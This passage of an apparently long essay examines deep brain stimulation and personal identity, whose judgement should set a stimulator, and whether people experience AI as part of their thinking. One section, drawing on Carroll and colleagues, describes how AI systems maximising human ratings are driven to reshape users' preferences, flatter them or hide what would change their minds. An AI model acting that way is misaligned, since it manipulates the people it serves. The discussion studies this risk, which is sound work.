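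The argument applies to the gambler, who can explain his bets only by pointing to his electrodes. It applies equally to Adrian, whose openness appeared within minutes of the current starting. Yet Adrian tells an unusually good story. He arranged his whole life around his illness, chose an operation to escape it, and then recognised some of his father's habits in himself. His story is consistent with the known facts, but so is his wife's, in which the operation relieved his compulsions and also made him less tactful. De Haan and colleagues object that the narrative theory gives no grounds for choosing between "this is a side effect" and "this is who I am", which is what Adrian and his wife disagree about.

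Schechtman also suggests that patients can see the results of treatment as part of their story because they chose it, and that clinicians can help families prepare that story before the operation. This advice might have helped Adrian's marriage, but it would be bad for the gambler, who needs someone to change his settings, not a better way of describing himself. De Haan and colleagues add that people want a change to express who they are, which is a much higher standard than fitting it into a plausible story.

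The bioethicist Françoise Baylis also sees the self as a story, but denies that anyone writes it alone. We put forward a version of ourselves, and it becomes who we are only if other people accept it at least a little. On this view, there is no true self for a stimulator to damage. Baylis grants that an operation can interrupt a life, but so can marriage, losing a job or Parkinson's disease itself. If every interruption threatened identity, it would be trivially true that DBS does. She also thinks that someone like Mr Garrison can explain himself perfectly well by including his consent to the operation in his story. For her, DBS threatens identity only when it damages agency so badly that someone can no longer take a real part in writing their own life, and pathological gambling is one of her examples.

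So Baylis concludes, as most people would want, that the gambler is losing himself and Adrian is not. Her reason is that the stimulation, not the man's own choice, explains the bets. But the stimulation presumably also explains why Adrian talks to strangers in shops. The difference between the two men must be that the gambler can't stop. That is a fact about control, and it would matter just as much without a theory of identity.

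Baylis's requirement that others go along with the story does not resolve Adrian's case either, because his wife won't. On Baylis's account, someone in his position could revise his story, find people who accept it, or decide that the others are mistaken. Any of these would restore the balance between how he sees himself and how the people around him see him. Divorcing his wife would also restore it, but it wouldn't show whether she was right.

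### The attitudes that hold up the rest

Schechtman asks how a change came about and whether the person can account for it. Witt, Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Brain Stimulation and the Search for Identity*, ask which part of the person has changed. They start with the case of a 38-year-old journalist who had lived with Parkinson's disease for 30 years and said that fighting it gave her life meaning. DBS improved her movement by 75%. After 18 months, she had lost her taste for work and for life, had stopped working, and was no longer interested in her family. She said, "I don't recognize myself anymore."

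Witt and colleagues compare a person's attitudes to the walls of a building, some of which hold the building up while others can be removed without much harm. Someone who learns that it isn't windy outside changes one belief, but someone who firmly believed in God and stops believing has to change countless others. They call the load-bearing attitudes a person's core, and they hold that people change who they are when their core changes. They imagine a woman called Sheila, who cares a great deal about her grandmother and plans to buy her roses. When Sheila learns that her grandmother doesn't like flowers, she drops the plan. She is no different as a person, because she dropped it for the sake of something she still cares about.

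Witt and colleagues reject the better-known idea, which they attribute to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that an attitude becomes central when a person reflects on it and endorses it. She must endorse it from some standpoint. If that standpoint consists of the desires that matter most to her, she already has a core, so endorsement can't be what creates it. Witt and colleagues therefore accept that people receive some of their core attitudes from upbringing, manipulation or perhaps a stimulator.

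Witt and colleagues' model fits the journalist well, since much of the rest of her life presumably depended on her work and family. On the same model, Adrian is probably still himself. Most of the OCD patients whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed had kept their convictions and behaved differently, and few other attitudes would depend on a new taste for Johnny Cash. His wife might answer that many of his attitudes did depend on his consideration for other people. The model could not settle the disagreement, because it includes no rule for how many other attitudes must depend on one before it belongs to the core.

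The gambler is a harder case. If he hates what he is doing, his core is intact, and he loses his house without any change of identity. Witt and colleagues could fairly reply that a disaster need not be a change of identity. But if he stops caring about the house and the marriage, his core has changed. We still can't say whether the change is foreign to him, because a person's core can also change through their own thinking, as when someone thinks hard about their faith and loses it. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know where the new attitude came from. Witt and colleagues have ruled that out as a test of what belongs to the core, and they offer no other test of whether a new core is the person's own.

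The model is also hard to apply in a clinic. Personality questionnaires, such as the one Scharfenort and colleagues adapted, measure traits like extraversion, but not how a person's attitudes depend on one another. Lewis and colleagues (2014) gave several personality scales to 27 people with Parkinson's disease and also interviewed them and their caregivers. In the interviews, 6 patients and 10 caregivers said that the patient had changed, but the scales did not detect these changes. Witt and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with interviews over time, including interviews with caregivers, which seems sensible even if one rejects their theory.

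### When every change counts

Roy Dings and Leon de Bruin decline to choose between these theories. They apply the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's pattern theory of self, which holds that a self is a pattern of many aspects. The version that de Haan and colleagues describe has eight: embodied, experiential, affective, intersubjective, psychological, narrative, extended and situated. A clinician can compare a patient's pattern before and after the operation.

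A team using this approach is unlikely to miss anything. They would notice the gambler's new urge, the damage to his marriage and the change in how he described himself. They would also notice Adrian's higher spirits, his new way with strangers, the strain on his marriage and his talk of Adrian-1 and Adrian-2. But these two lists look much the same. De Haan and colleagues object that the theory only lists aspects of the self, without explaining how they relate or which matter most. De Bruin and colleagues accept that none of the aspects is necessary or sufficient for being a particular self. That makes it hard to say which loss would amount to losing oneself.

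Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer define personality so broadly that it includes the senses, movement and basic bodily states. On their view, a stimulator that steadies someone's hand has changed their personality. They conclude that the decisive ethical question is whether patients themselves find the change good or bad, and that asking whether deep brain stimulation changes personality is no use in ethics. This view deserves more respect than it usually gets, because it relies on the person who has to live with the result and clinicians can use it before philosophers agree on what personality is.

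Witt and colleagues object that such a broad definition would make us all new people several times a day, for example when we eat breakfast. Synofzik and Schlaepfer could accept this, since they don't think the definition should carry any moral weight. A better objection is that their question has no stable answer for the gambler, who might say he was enjoying himself while the current was on and be horrified once it was off. Adrian's answer is stable, but he gives it quickly because he is happy. His wife's objection then counts only as far as he cares about it. De Haan and colleagues add that stimulation can affect a patient's judgement as well as the thing judged, and that nobody has said how a patient should decide whether a change is good.

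### Discovering a self or creating one

Liking a change is also different from thinking it is one's own. Janet, for example, disliked some of the changes in herself but claimed them as hers. Another of de Haan's patients had been too insecure to speak up before the operation. Now she did, "Sometimes a bit too much", but she was sure that this belonged to her. The interviews give less direct evidence of welcome changes that feel foreign. The closest example is Peter's surprise at accepting an invitation. De Haan and colleagues also mention that patients may come to reject a manic state as "unrealistically good". They conclude that patients can have good reason to keep a change they dislike if it feels like their own, or to reject one they enjoy if it doesn't.

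So authenticity needs its own test. According to social psychology research that Pugh cites, many people believe in a true self, and they can compare the change with what the person was like before. The gambler had been stingy, so the gambling is foreign. Adrian may have been open all along, so his change may be authentic.

Nobody can observe the true self directly. Adrian fell ill too young to have a healthy adult self to go by, and a resemblance to his father is weak evidence. The gambler might claim that he had always longed to take risks but never dared. Pugh adds that people tend to see the true self, their own or someone else's, as good and moral. If so, people who like Adrian's new openness will tend to conclude that it was in him all along, while his wife, who preferred the quieter man, will not. They may really be disagreeing about which Adrian is better.

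The alternative is that people create themselves. Mackenzie and Walker, whose view *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* summarises, hold that people have no pre-existing inner self to find, and instead build one by interpreting their history and forming plans. David DeGrazia argues that a change in a person is authentic if it comes from their own autonomous choices. This seems to favour Adrian, who chose his operation and embraces the result. But he never chose to be tactless, and the gambler also chose his operation. If consenting to surgery makes everything that follows authentic, then the gambling is authentic too. Maartje Schermer instead requires that the person identify with the change afterwards, but it is unclear on what basis they would do so. If a further desire settles it, de Haan and colleagues ask what makes that desire the person's own, and the same question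 arises for each desire after that.

*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) takes something from both sides. On Pugh's account, some parts of a character are more or less fixed, but people choose which of them to develop and which to play down. Their choices make sense only against values and beliefs that stay fairly stable over time. The paper also distinguishes the authenticity of a person's traits from the authenticity of their values. A clinician can therefore usefully ask whether a new habit fits with what the patient has long cared about. Gambling does not fit with a lifetime of careful saving. Adrian's openness presumably fits his wish to spend time with friends, but his tactlessness may not fit his wish to stay happily married.

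This seems the most useful test so far because it gives different answers about the two men, and about different parts of Adrian's behaviour. But it only works if the older values are the patient's own. Adrian had OCD for most of his life, and his values must have formed partly around it. If he now cares less about what other people think, he may be abandoning a lifelong value or recovering from a fear he used to mistake for a value. This may be why *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* predicts that there will be no straightforward answer to whether DBS for psychiatric disorders helps or harms authenticity.

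### Kraemer's dilemma

Felicitas Kraemer argues that being oneself and governing oneself can conflict. Her example is a 62-year-old Dutch patient described by Leentjens and colleagues (2004). Stimulation relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and his doctors no longer considered him competent to decide. When they adjusted the stimulator, his mind cleared, but he could not get out of bed. They asked him to choose while he was lucid, and he chose the stimulation, knowing that he would have to live in a psychiatric ward.

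The philosopher Walter Glannon interprets this as a decision about quality of life, in which the man gave up his mental competence so that he could move. Kraemer suggests he may also have felt like himself only while manic. She imagines him saying that the man who drives too fast, sleeps around and gets into debt is really him, and that the sensible life he led before was never his own. In that case, he would have had to choose between being able to make his own decisions and feeling like himself.

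Kraemer's interpretation goes beyond the record, since she constructs the speech by analogy with other cases. Critics also object that on many theories a decision is autonomous only if it reflects the person's authentic self, so autonomy and authenticity can't conflict in this way. This objection depends partly on definitions. Kraemer uses "autonomy" for mental competence and "authenticity" for a feeling of being oneself, and in those senses the two can conflict. For example, a manic person can feel very much like himself and be unable to manage a bank account. But unless there is some further reason to trust that feeling, he is choosing between his competence and a feeling that may not reflect his true self.

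His decision looks less paradoxical given Pugh's distinction between autonomy in a single decision and autonomy over a whole life. The man made one competent decision that took away much of his power to make others. Adrian faces no such dilemma, since he feels like himself and nothing suggests that he can't make his own decisions. The gambler would face it only if he felt more like himself when gambling.

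### Is identity the wrong question?

Some philosophers think the debate's focus on identity is a mistake. Sabine Müller and colleagues worry that disputed theories of identity could undermine legal tools such as advance directives, which record patients' wishes in case they later cannot decide for themselves. A directive makes sense only if the patient is still the person who signed it. Pugh answers that many of the writers they criticise meant narrative identity, and so were not questioning whether the patient is still the same person. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?*, a reply to Müller, notes that patients and families raise the subject themselves. Some call the treatment "a second birth", and others no longer feel like themselves.

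Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie (2019) make a different criticism in *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*. They think that the debate frames the problem too narrowly, and that extreme cases such as mania raise a different kind of concern, not just a greater degree of the one most patients face as they adjust to treatment. This seems right about the gambler, who can't stop doing something that is ruining him, and Adrian, who has a new life that his wife doesn't like. We probably shouldn't expect one measure of lost identity to cover both.

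Eliza Goddard goes furthest, arguing that it is a mistake to ask whether DBS threatens identity, whatever the answer, because the question hides what matters ethically, which is whether someone's actions and beliefs are their own. On her account, a self emerges as people use the skills of governing themselves, which they learn and practise with other people. It is not found or made directly. So she would ask which of these skills the stimulation has damaged and which it has strengthened.

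Her question works well for both men. The gambler can no longer keep to his own purposes. Adrian has gained a great deal, since he can go out, enjoy his friends and plan a day without fear, but he may have lost some of his ability to notice when he is annoying people. A therapist might help with that loss, whereas he and his wife could have argued forever about whether he is still Adrian. Goddard's view also explains why Baylis was right about the gambler, since that judgment rested mostly on Baylis's exception for lost agency.

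Pugh agrees that agency and autonomy matter, but he worries about how much say other people should have. If a change is truly a patient's own only when those around him accept it, his wife could gain something close to a veto over who he is. Whether his decisions count as autonomous would then depend on others' approval. Pugh wants families to help interpret a change while still recognizing the value of living in one's own way, even when others think it is a bad way. Goddard could reply that the skills she has in mind include trusting one's own judgement, but she would still need to say what happens when a husband and wife disagree.

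Pugh argues that "changed personality" is too vague to tell us whether a change matters morally. The change may make the patient's life better or worse, and it may also affect autonomy, either by producing urges the patient can't control or by altering the patient's values. Doshi and Bhargava describe an elderly man who developed aggressive sexual urges under stimulation. Once he had satisfied them, he returned to his usual self and admitted that he couldn't control them. Patients and clinicians revisit the decision to use DBS as treatment goes on. This man could still weigh the urges against the benefits of treatment, because they did not reflect his values. Stimulation that altered his values would be more serious, because he would then be judging the treatment by standards it had given him. Pugh is somewhat reassured that de Haan's patients mostly kept their values, though the evidence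 is limited.

If Goddard and Pugh are right, nobody has to decide whether Adrian-2 is the same man as Adrian-1. We can ask whether he can do what he means to do, whether he still cares about the same things and, if not, whether he would stand by the change if he understood how it came about. Sharp and Wasserman turn this last question into a condition for moral responsibility. A person is responsible for acting on a desire only if he would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on its origin, with nothing distorting his judgement. This would excuse a gambler who despised his habit. They also imagine a gambler who loses his money and thinks the excitement was worth it. He could be responsible for his bets if he knew about the electrodes and would still think so after clear reflection.

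This comes closest to a test that could tell a side effect from the person, but the reflection is imaginary, so somebody has to guess its outcome. Sharp and Wasserman suggest looking at how abrupt and how large the change was, and the circumstances in which it happened. Judged by abruptness and size, Adrian's change is at least as suspicious as the gambler's, so the guess would have to rest mostly on what he says now and how far we trust it.

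Even if Adrian passed every test, his wife would still have a complaint, because she may have lost the marriage she had. No theory of his identity can settle what he owes her, or how much weight clinicians should give a patient's marriage when they choose the settings. Patients will probably also keep asking whether a change is really theirs, as 12 of de Haan's 18 did. De Haan and colleagues think a therapist may not need a theory to deal with this, and can simply ask whether the changes fit the patient and whether the family disagrees. That seems right as long as the patient's answer stays the same. Pugh doubts that doctors can always tell from current medical ethics which decision to respect when a patient wants one thing with the stimulation on and another with it off.

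## If a device changes a person's judgement, whose judgement should set it?

The doctors of the 62-year-old man in Kraemer's dilemma needed to know whose judgement should set his device, whatever he felt about his true self. The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described his case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). He entered hospital after three years of DBS, and a mood stabiliser did not relieve his mania. His doctors could find no setting that left him both lucid and able to get out of bed.

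Such settings had once existed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, explain that a lower setting did too little for his movement and a higher one left him disinhibited, with poor judgement. The range between the two narrowed as the disease progressed, until no setting avoided both problems. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, and he chose a chronic psychiatric ward over a nursing home. He was legally committed there, in accordance with his own wishes. Presumably this also meant that he couldn't leave once he was manic again, so the choice he had made while lucid would stand.

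Medical law generally supports what the doctors did. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses the Mental Capacity Act of England and Wales as its example. The Act presumes that patients can decide for themselves. Anyone who challenges this has to show that, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, the patient cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. For each decision, the patient either has capacity or does not. By a test like this, the manic man could not decide for himself, but the bedridden man could.

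But the man was hardly a neutral judge while he was bedridden. He was deciding whether to stay that way, and he might have cared less about walking if he had been able to walk. The doctors were also lucky that he gave the answer he would very probably have given while manic. If he had chosen the nursing home while lucid, they would have had to turn down the current of someone who could move and felt wonderful, and who would have protested until the lower current changed his mind.

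### Competent either way

A device can also change what patients choose while leaving them legally able to choose. Meier and D'Sa call this a supra-threshold effect, unlike a threshold effect, which makes a patient competent or incompetent. They imagine Ruth, who has DBS for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. One operation would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. The other is harder to recover from but might remove it. With the stimulator on, Ruth's mood is low and she doesn't think the second operation is worth the risk, but with the stimulator off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands her options equally well either way, so the law gives no reason to prefer either answer.

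Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask patients like Ruth twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. This is practical because most of the effect of DBS wears off within hours, whereas some psychiatric drugs take weeks to leave the body. If the two answers match, Meier and D'Sa treat the preference as unaffected by the stimulation. If the answers differ, the doctors at least know there is a problem. But patients do not always judge better with the device off. Margaret, another invented patient, has epilepsy, and without stimulation her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh what doctors tell her.

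The proposal seems sensible, but matching answers prove less than Meier and D'Sa suggest. They acknowledge that the electrodes leave scars and that the stimulation may cause minor long-term changes in the brain, which remain when the current stops. Switching the device off also brings back the illness, which influences the patient's judgement too. The two answers can therefore match because the stimulation and the illness favour the same one. This may have happened to the Dutch patient, since mania would have made him like the stimulation while it was on, and immobility made him need it while it was off.

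Ruth's decision is at least about something other than her stimulator. A patient choosing the setting itself has to judge, in the state of mind each setting produces, whether to stay in that state.

### Asking for more

*Becoming more oneself* mentions that some people with OCD have felt very happy at particular settings, and mania or a milder form of it is a known side effect of DBS for OCD. Suppose a woman's compulsions are under control, and she asks her doctor to raise the current a little because she has never felt so good. If she were taking a drug, she could take an extra tablet or skip one on her own. Leentjens and colleagues point out that DBS patients depend largely on the doctor for their settings, so the doctor can't avoid deciding.

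There are good reasons to agree to her request. She has probably had little happiness in years of illness, and happiness is a benefit even if that wasn't the device's purpose. De Haan and colleagues also warn against needlessly treating patients' experiences as symptoms. But the request may come from the stimulation. De Haan and colleagues compare such a patient to someone who is drunk and so is unlikely to see anything wrong with being drunk.

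The comparison with drinking is a reason to ask her when she is sober, not to refuse her outright, since we do let people drink. The doctor could lower the current for a week or two and ask again, and if she still wanted more, the case for agreeing would be much stronger. The test is imperfect, because someone who has just lost the feeling of elation may want it back for the same reason that a smoker wants a cigarette. One of Thomson's patients found the loss of his elation terrible, like coming off a drug.

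### Do patients notice the change?

A doctor who relies on what patients say also assumes that they can see how they have changed. De Haan and colleagues doubt this, partly because of a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease. In that study, *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015), relatives saw an impulsiveness that the patients did not report. The finding comes from a single scale, which measures how little someone thinks before acting. Patients and relatives at a hospital in Oslo filled it in before surgery and again after three months of stimulation.

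The original evidence is weaker than this sounds. Only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed that scale both times. The relatives' ratings rose significantly and the patients' did not, but when Pham and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference on any part of the questionnaire. They also made many comparisons without correcting for the number, which makes chance findings more likely. The patients did rate themselves as less persistent than before, and they scored lower on a scale called self-transcendence, a change that Pham and colleagues connect with being more self-centred.

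*Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* (Pham, Skogseid and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, reports on the patients after a year of stimulation. Seventeen relatives still rated the patients as less thoughtful than before, by 1.9 points on average, but this change was no longer significant (p = 0.09). The patients also rated themselves as less thoughtful, by 1 point. The drop in persistence, which the patients reported themselves, remained significant.

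So this study is poor evidence that patients cannot judge themselves accurately. Interviews by Lewis and colleagues are slightly better evidence, since more caregivers than patients thought the patient's personality had changed. But caregivers can also be wrong. Scharfenort's DBS patients tended to think they had become more agreeable, while their relatives tended to think the opposite, and nobody could say who was right.

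De Haan and colleagues have a better argument, which does not depend on the questionnaires. If stimulation makes people more impulsive and less inclined to reflect, it will probably also affect how well they reflect on themselves. Several of their patients had become more careless in general and didn't worry much about how they had changed, although their partners sometimes did. The patients' lack of worry may have been part of the change.

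### Five candidates

One option is to follow the person's judgement from before treatment, perhaps through written instructions about what doctors should do if things go wrong. Stimulation had not yet affected their judgement then, but illness may have. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (2018) notes that Parkinson's disease often brings mood changes, anxiety, psychotic symptoms or cognitive problems that can impair a patient's capacity to consent. The problem is worse with OCD, because treatment is supposed to change how the person thinks. If the untreated person had the final say, their fears could rule out the recovery they had the operation to get.

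Richter would limit advance instructions to severe cases such as untreatable mania, where they could help much as they do in an irreversible coma. If only the patient's personality has changed, Richter thinks removing the device would be far too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for it beforehand. This seems right for removal, which takes surgery, but less obvious for a lower setting, which the patient can try for a week and reject.

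We could instead follow the person as they are now, since they have to live with the result. But *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) retells a case from Sensi and colleagues that counts against this. On the second day after his operation, a 64-year-old man attacked hospital staff and members of his own family, and he tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. The aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation, and an antipsychotic drug eventually brought it under control. Nobody would have let him set the stimulation himself that day. Most patients are nothing like him, so we could follow the present person whenever they pass a test of capacity. That rule still wouldn't settle Ruth's case, because she passes the test twice and gives two different answers.

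Later reflection seems fairer than either, because by then the person has tried both ways of living, and some patients do reject a manic state once it is over. But people always reflect in some state. If the woman who asked for more current reflects while it is high, she will probably approve, and if she reflects after the doctor has lowered it, we are again relying on her judgement at the lower setting. Reflection can also come too late, as it did for the gambler, whose family had sold the house by the time he could think clearly about his bets.

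The most cautious option is for the doctor to change the setting only if the patient wants the change before, during and after it. This might well have worked for the Dutch patient. For many others, the judgement they made when most frightened or most elated could block a change, and they would stay on whatever setting they happened to have.

The last option is a check by family and clinician. For *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Boulicault, Goering and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had had DBS for depression or OCD for 6 to 14 years and, separately, a close relative or partner of each. The relatives helped work out how the device was affecting the patient and whether the settings needed adjusting. They valued being part of the team and wanted more access to data. Relationships had mostly benefited, but even successful treatment brought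 new tensions over trust and autonomy. The patients were volunteers from a registry of 23 people, and all had a relative willing to take part, so families who had fallen out over the treatment were probably missing.

Relatives have interests of their own. De Haan and colleagues point out that they may never have known the patient without the illness, and may dislike a change because of its effect on the relationship. Both were true of Adrian's wife. A 2017 article, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections*, advises families to let patients decide what the family's shared values mean to them, because patients can feel alienated when others impose values on them. Giving relatives a say over the stimulator could therefore alienate the patient, as a bad setting can.

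De Haan and colleagues leave it to the therapist to weigh these judgements, who is responsible for limiting side effects, including changes in how patients treat other people. This is probably the best of the five in practice, because a clinician can ask the patient in different states and also listen to the family. But it settles only who decides. If the patient is competent and happy but the husband is miserable, the clinician still needs a reason to side with one of them.

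### The same problem in a formula

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed and can be represented by a single reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model includes the state of the world, *s*, and the state of the person, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next state of each depends on *s*, *θ* and the system's action, *a*. Each state of the person has its own reward function, so the same person can give an event a high number on Monday and a low one on Friday.

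They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At present he never wants to see them. If the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them and would be glad it had changed him.

A stimulator fits this model closely. Suppose a patient has a device with two settings, low and high, and his doctor chooses one each day for ten days. A day on low leaves him calm the next morning, and a day on high leaves him elated. He starts out calm. When calm, he rates a day on low at 6 and a day on high at 2. When elated, he rates a day on low at 1 and a day on high at 9. The doctor wants to choose the settings with the highest total rating over the ten days, but that total depends on which ratings count.

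| Whose ratings count | Ten days on low | Ten days on high | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient before the first day | 60 | 20 | Low |
| The patient as he is each day | 60 | 83 | High |
| The patient as he is at the end | 60 | 90 | High |
| The calm and the elated patient, who must both accept any change | 60 (calm), 10 (elated) | 20 (calm), 90 (elated) | Whichever he is already on |

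The total of 83 comes from a rating of 2 for the high setting on the first day, when he is still calm, and 9 on each of the next nine days, when he is elated. Under any of these rules, switching settings partway through is no better than keeping the better of the two settings throughout. A family or clinician could pick either setting, depending on which version of the patient they trusted.

Counting each day's own ratings rewards the doctor for making the patient easier to please, even though it seems to respect the person living that day. Over two days, the low setting still has the higher total, 12 to 11, but over three days the high setting does, 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the system can change the person once and irreversibly. If the person's long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average they could have had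 without it, a system that maximises these ratings will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. In this example, the average is 9 with the change and 6 without it.

Short-sighted systems are not necessarily safe. A doctor who looked only one day ahead would keep the calm man on the low setting and the elated man on the high one. Carroll and colleagues add that some influence brings immediate gains but does harm later. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

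Judging everything from the end is worse. Under this rule, the high setting becomes the better choice after a single day, because the patient wakes up elated and rates the day at 9. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A chatbot can earn high ratings by flattering them or by hiding what would have changed their minds. Systems that recommend videos or posts by counting clicks are closer to the rule that uses each day's own ratings.

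Using the patient's initial ratings avoids these incentives in the example, but only because he was calm when he gave them. If the doctor had first recorded the ratings when the patient was elated, the totals would be 10 for low and 90 for high, and the rule would keep him elated permanently. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also borrow a story from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original wish would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him writing while he was miserable. The Dutch patient's choice carried a similar risk, because he made it in one state of mind and had to live with it in another.

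Carroll and colleagues develop the rule that everyone must agree most carefully. Under it, the system may act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In the stimulator example, the rule leaves the patient where he is, and someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. It could mean leaving the setting alone or switching the device off, which would have opposite effects on a man whose device is already set to high.

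Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment. The others include using the ratings the person would have developed without the system, forbidding the system to influence the person at all, and picking one reward function as the correct one. They conclude that every definition either leads to influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Their toy examples show that each definition fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail in real use. However, Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows all the person's reward functions and how they change. No real system or doctor knows this, so real cases should be harder.

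The same numbers fit a very different case. Suppose low leaves the patient with untreated depression and high treats it effectively. While depressed, he rates a day in bed at 6 and a day with his friends at 2, because he expects nothing good to come of seeing them. After treatment, he rates them at 1 and 9. Most people would now choose high without much hesitation, although every number is the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob, whose story they can retell so that the influence seems desirable. The right choice may depend on something the ratings leave out.

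In medicine, the ratings leave out, among other things, whether the person can understand and weigh the options. The Dutch doctors used this ability to decide whom to ask, which worked because the patient lacked it while manic. The same test can't settle the matter when someone is equally clear-headed in both states but wants different things in each. In that case, asking twice, trying the other setting for a while and listening to the family can all improve the decision, but someone still has to make it.

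Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what to do when wishes change. Good friends and good doctors do this. They also often disagree about particular cases, and they can usually be asked to explain themselves.

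## Do people experience AI systems as part of their own thinking?

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to ask friends, and some use them so much that they say they think with AI. They could mean that the AI is literally part of their mind because of the role it plays in their life. They could mean that it only feels like part of them, so that its words and conclusions seem to be their own. Or they could mean that they depend on it and do badly without it.

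Any of these claims can be true without the others. A tourist who can't get around a city without a guide depends on the guide, but the guide isn't part of the tourist's mind and doesn't feel like part of it. Someone can feel sure that they made up a tune they once heard on the radio. And if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook is part of his mind even if he finds it a nuisance. Writers on AI sometimes offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

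### What goes when the AI goes

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, define a cognitive extender as something outside a person, physical or virtual, that works closely enough with them to improve their thinking, with all of the improvement lost when it is gone. Sometimes the person ends up thinking less well than before they had it, because their own skill has declined in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI.

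They explain the idea with translation. Someone who gives a program a novel and gets back a finished translation has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the translation and learns its techniques can then translate without the program. An extended translator works with the program all day, leaving it the easy sentences, translating the ones it is likely to get wrong, and correcting its mistakes. Together they translate better than either would alone. By this definition, Leggett's seizure forecaster was only partly an extender, because she could still recognise an approaching seizure without it.

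Someone who loses an ability when a system is removed depended on that system, but it was not necessarily part of their thinking. A diplomat who loses a human interpreter also loses an ability. So for a system to count as extending its user's thinking, Hernández-Orallo and Vold also require that it be closely and interactively coupled with the user and that it lack autonomy. They admit the lines are blurry, and say a parent can sometimes extend a child's thinking.

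*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) sets out the common view that a calculator helps us get a multiplication right without making us better at mathematics, since it does the mathematics for us. A defender of the extended mind thesis would say that we should measure the ability of the person and calculator together. Taking the calculator away can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the person to do worse without it.

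In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, it makes little sense to worry that AI will contaminate a purely human mind, because there never was one. But Clark doesn't think every extension is good for us. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep the thinking we delegate from degrading the rest of our thinking.

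This advice fits awkwardly with his older condition that people usually trust an extension without scrutiny. Perhaps they could scrutinise it first and trust it afterwards, as someone might check a new watch against a reliable clock for a week and then rely on it. But an AI system, unlike a watch, may have changed a month later, so a week of checking is less useful.

### AI that gets there first

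Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, add a System 0, an artificial layer that prepares the information the other two work on. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, give the example of the AI summaries at the top of a Google search. Users once decided which websites were worth reading, but now the AI has made much of that decision before they start to think. Similarly, drivers tend to treat a navigation app's route as the way there rather than as a recommendation. A more speculative example is a watch that tells its wearers they are tired before they have asked themselves whether they are.

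Newspaper editors also decide what readers see, but Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper sends the same pages to everybody, whereas AI systems adjust to each user and the user responds to them. They treat extension as a matter of degree, increasing with trust, reliability, personalisation and habitual use. But personalisation seems a better reason to think an influence is strong than to think it is part of the person. A friend who knows someone's tastes and sends them articles every morning may influence them more than any editor does, but the friend is still a separate person.

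Some of Ganapini and colleagues' evidence concerns dependence, such as a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had become worse at finding their own way. Other evidence concerns effects that outlast the AI. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI went on making its mistakes after the help stopped. Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign of deep integration. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, it counts against extension, because whatever remains after the AI has gone is something the person has learned, as they might learn a prejudice from a teacher. Someone could lose a skill and keep a bias, but if both losing an effect and keeping it support the claim that AI has become part of the mind, it is hard to see what would count against that claim.

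The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger doubts that the change goes so deep. In *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, published in Communications of the ACM, he asks whether people who don't use ChatGPT are really so different from those who do.

### The case for a partner

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, distinguish three ways of thinking about AI: as a tool, as a social agent and as part of the self. They favour the last, but a chatbot mostly seems like a social agent. It calls its user "you", it can disagree, and people ask it questions because they expect answers they don't already have.

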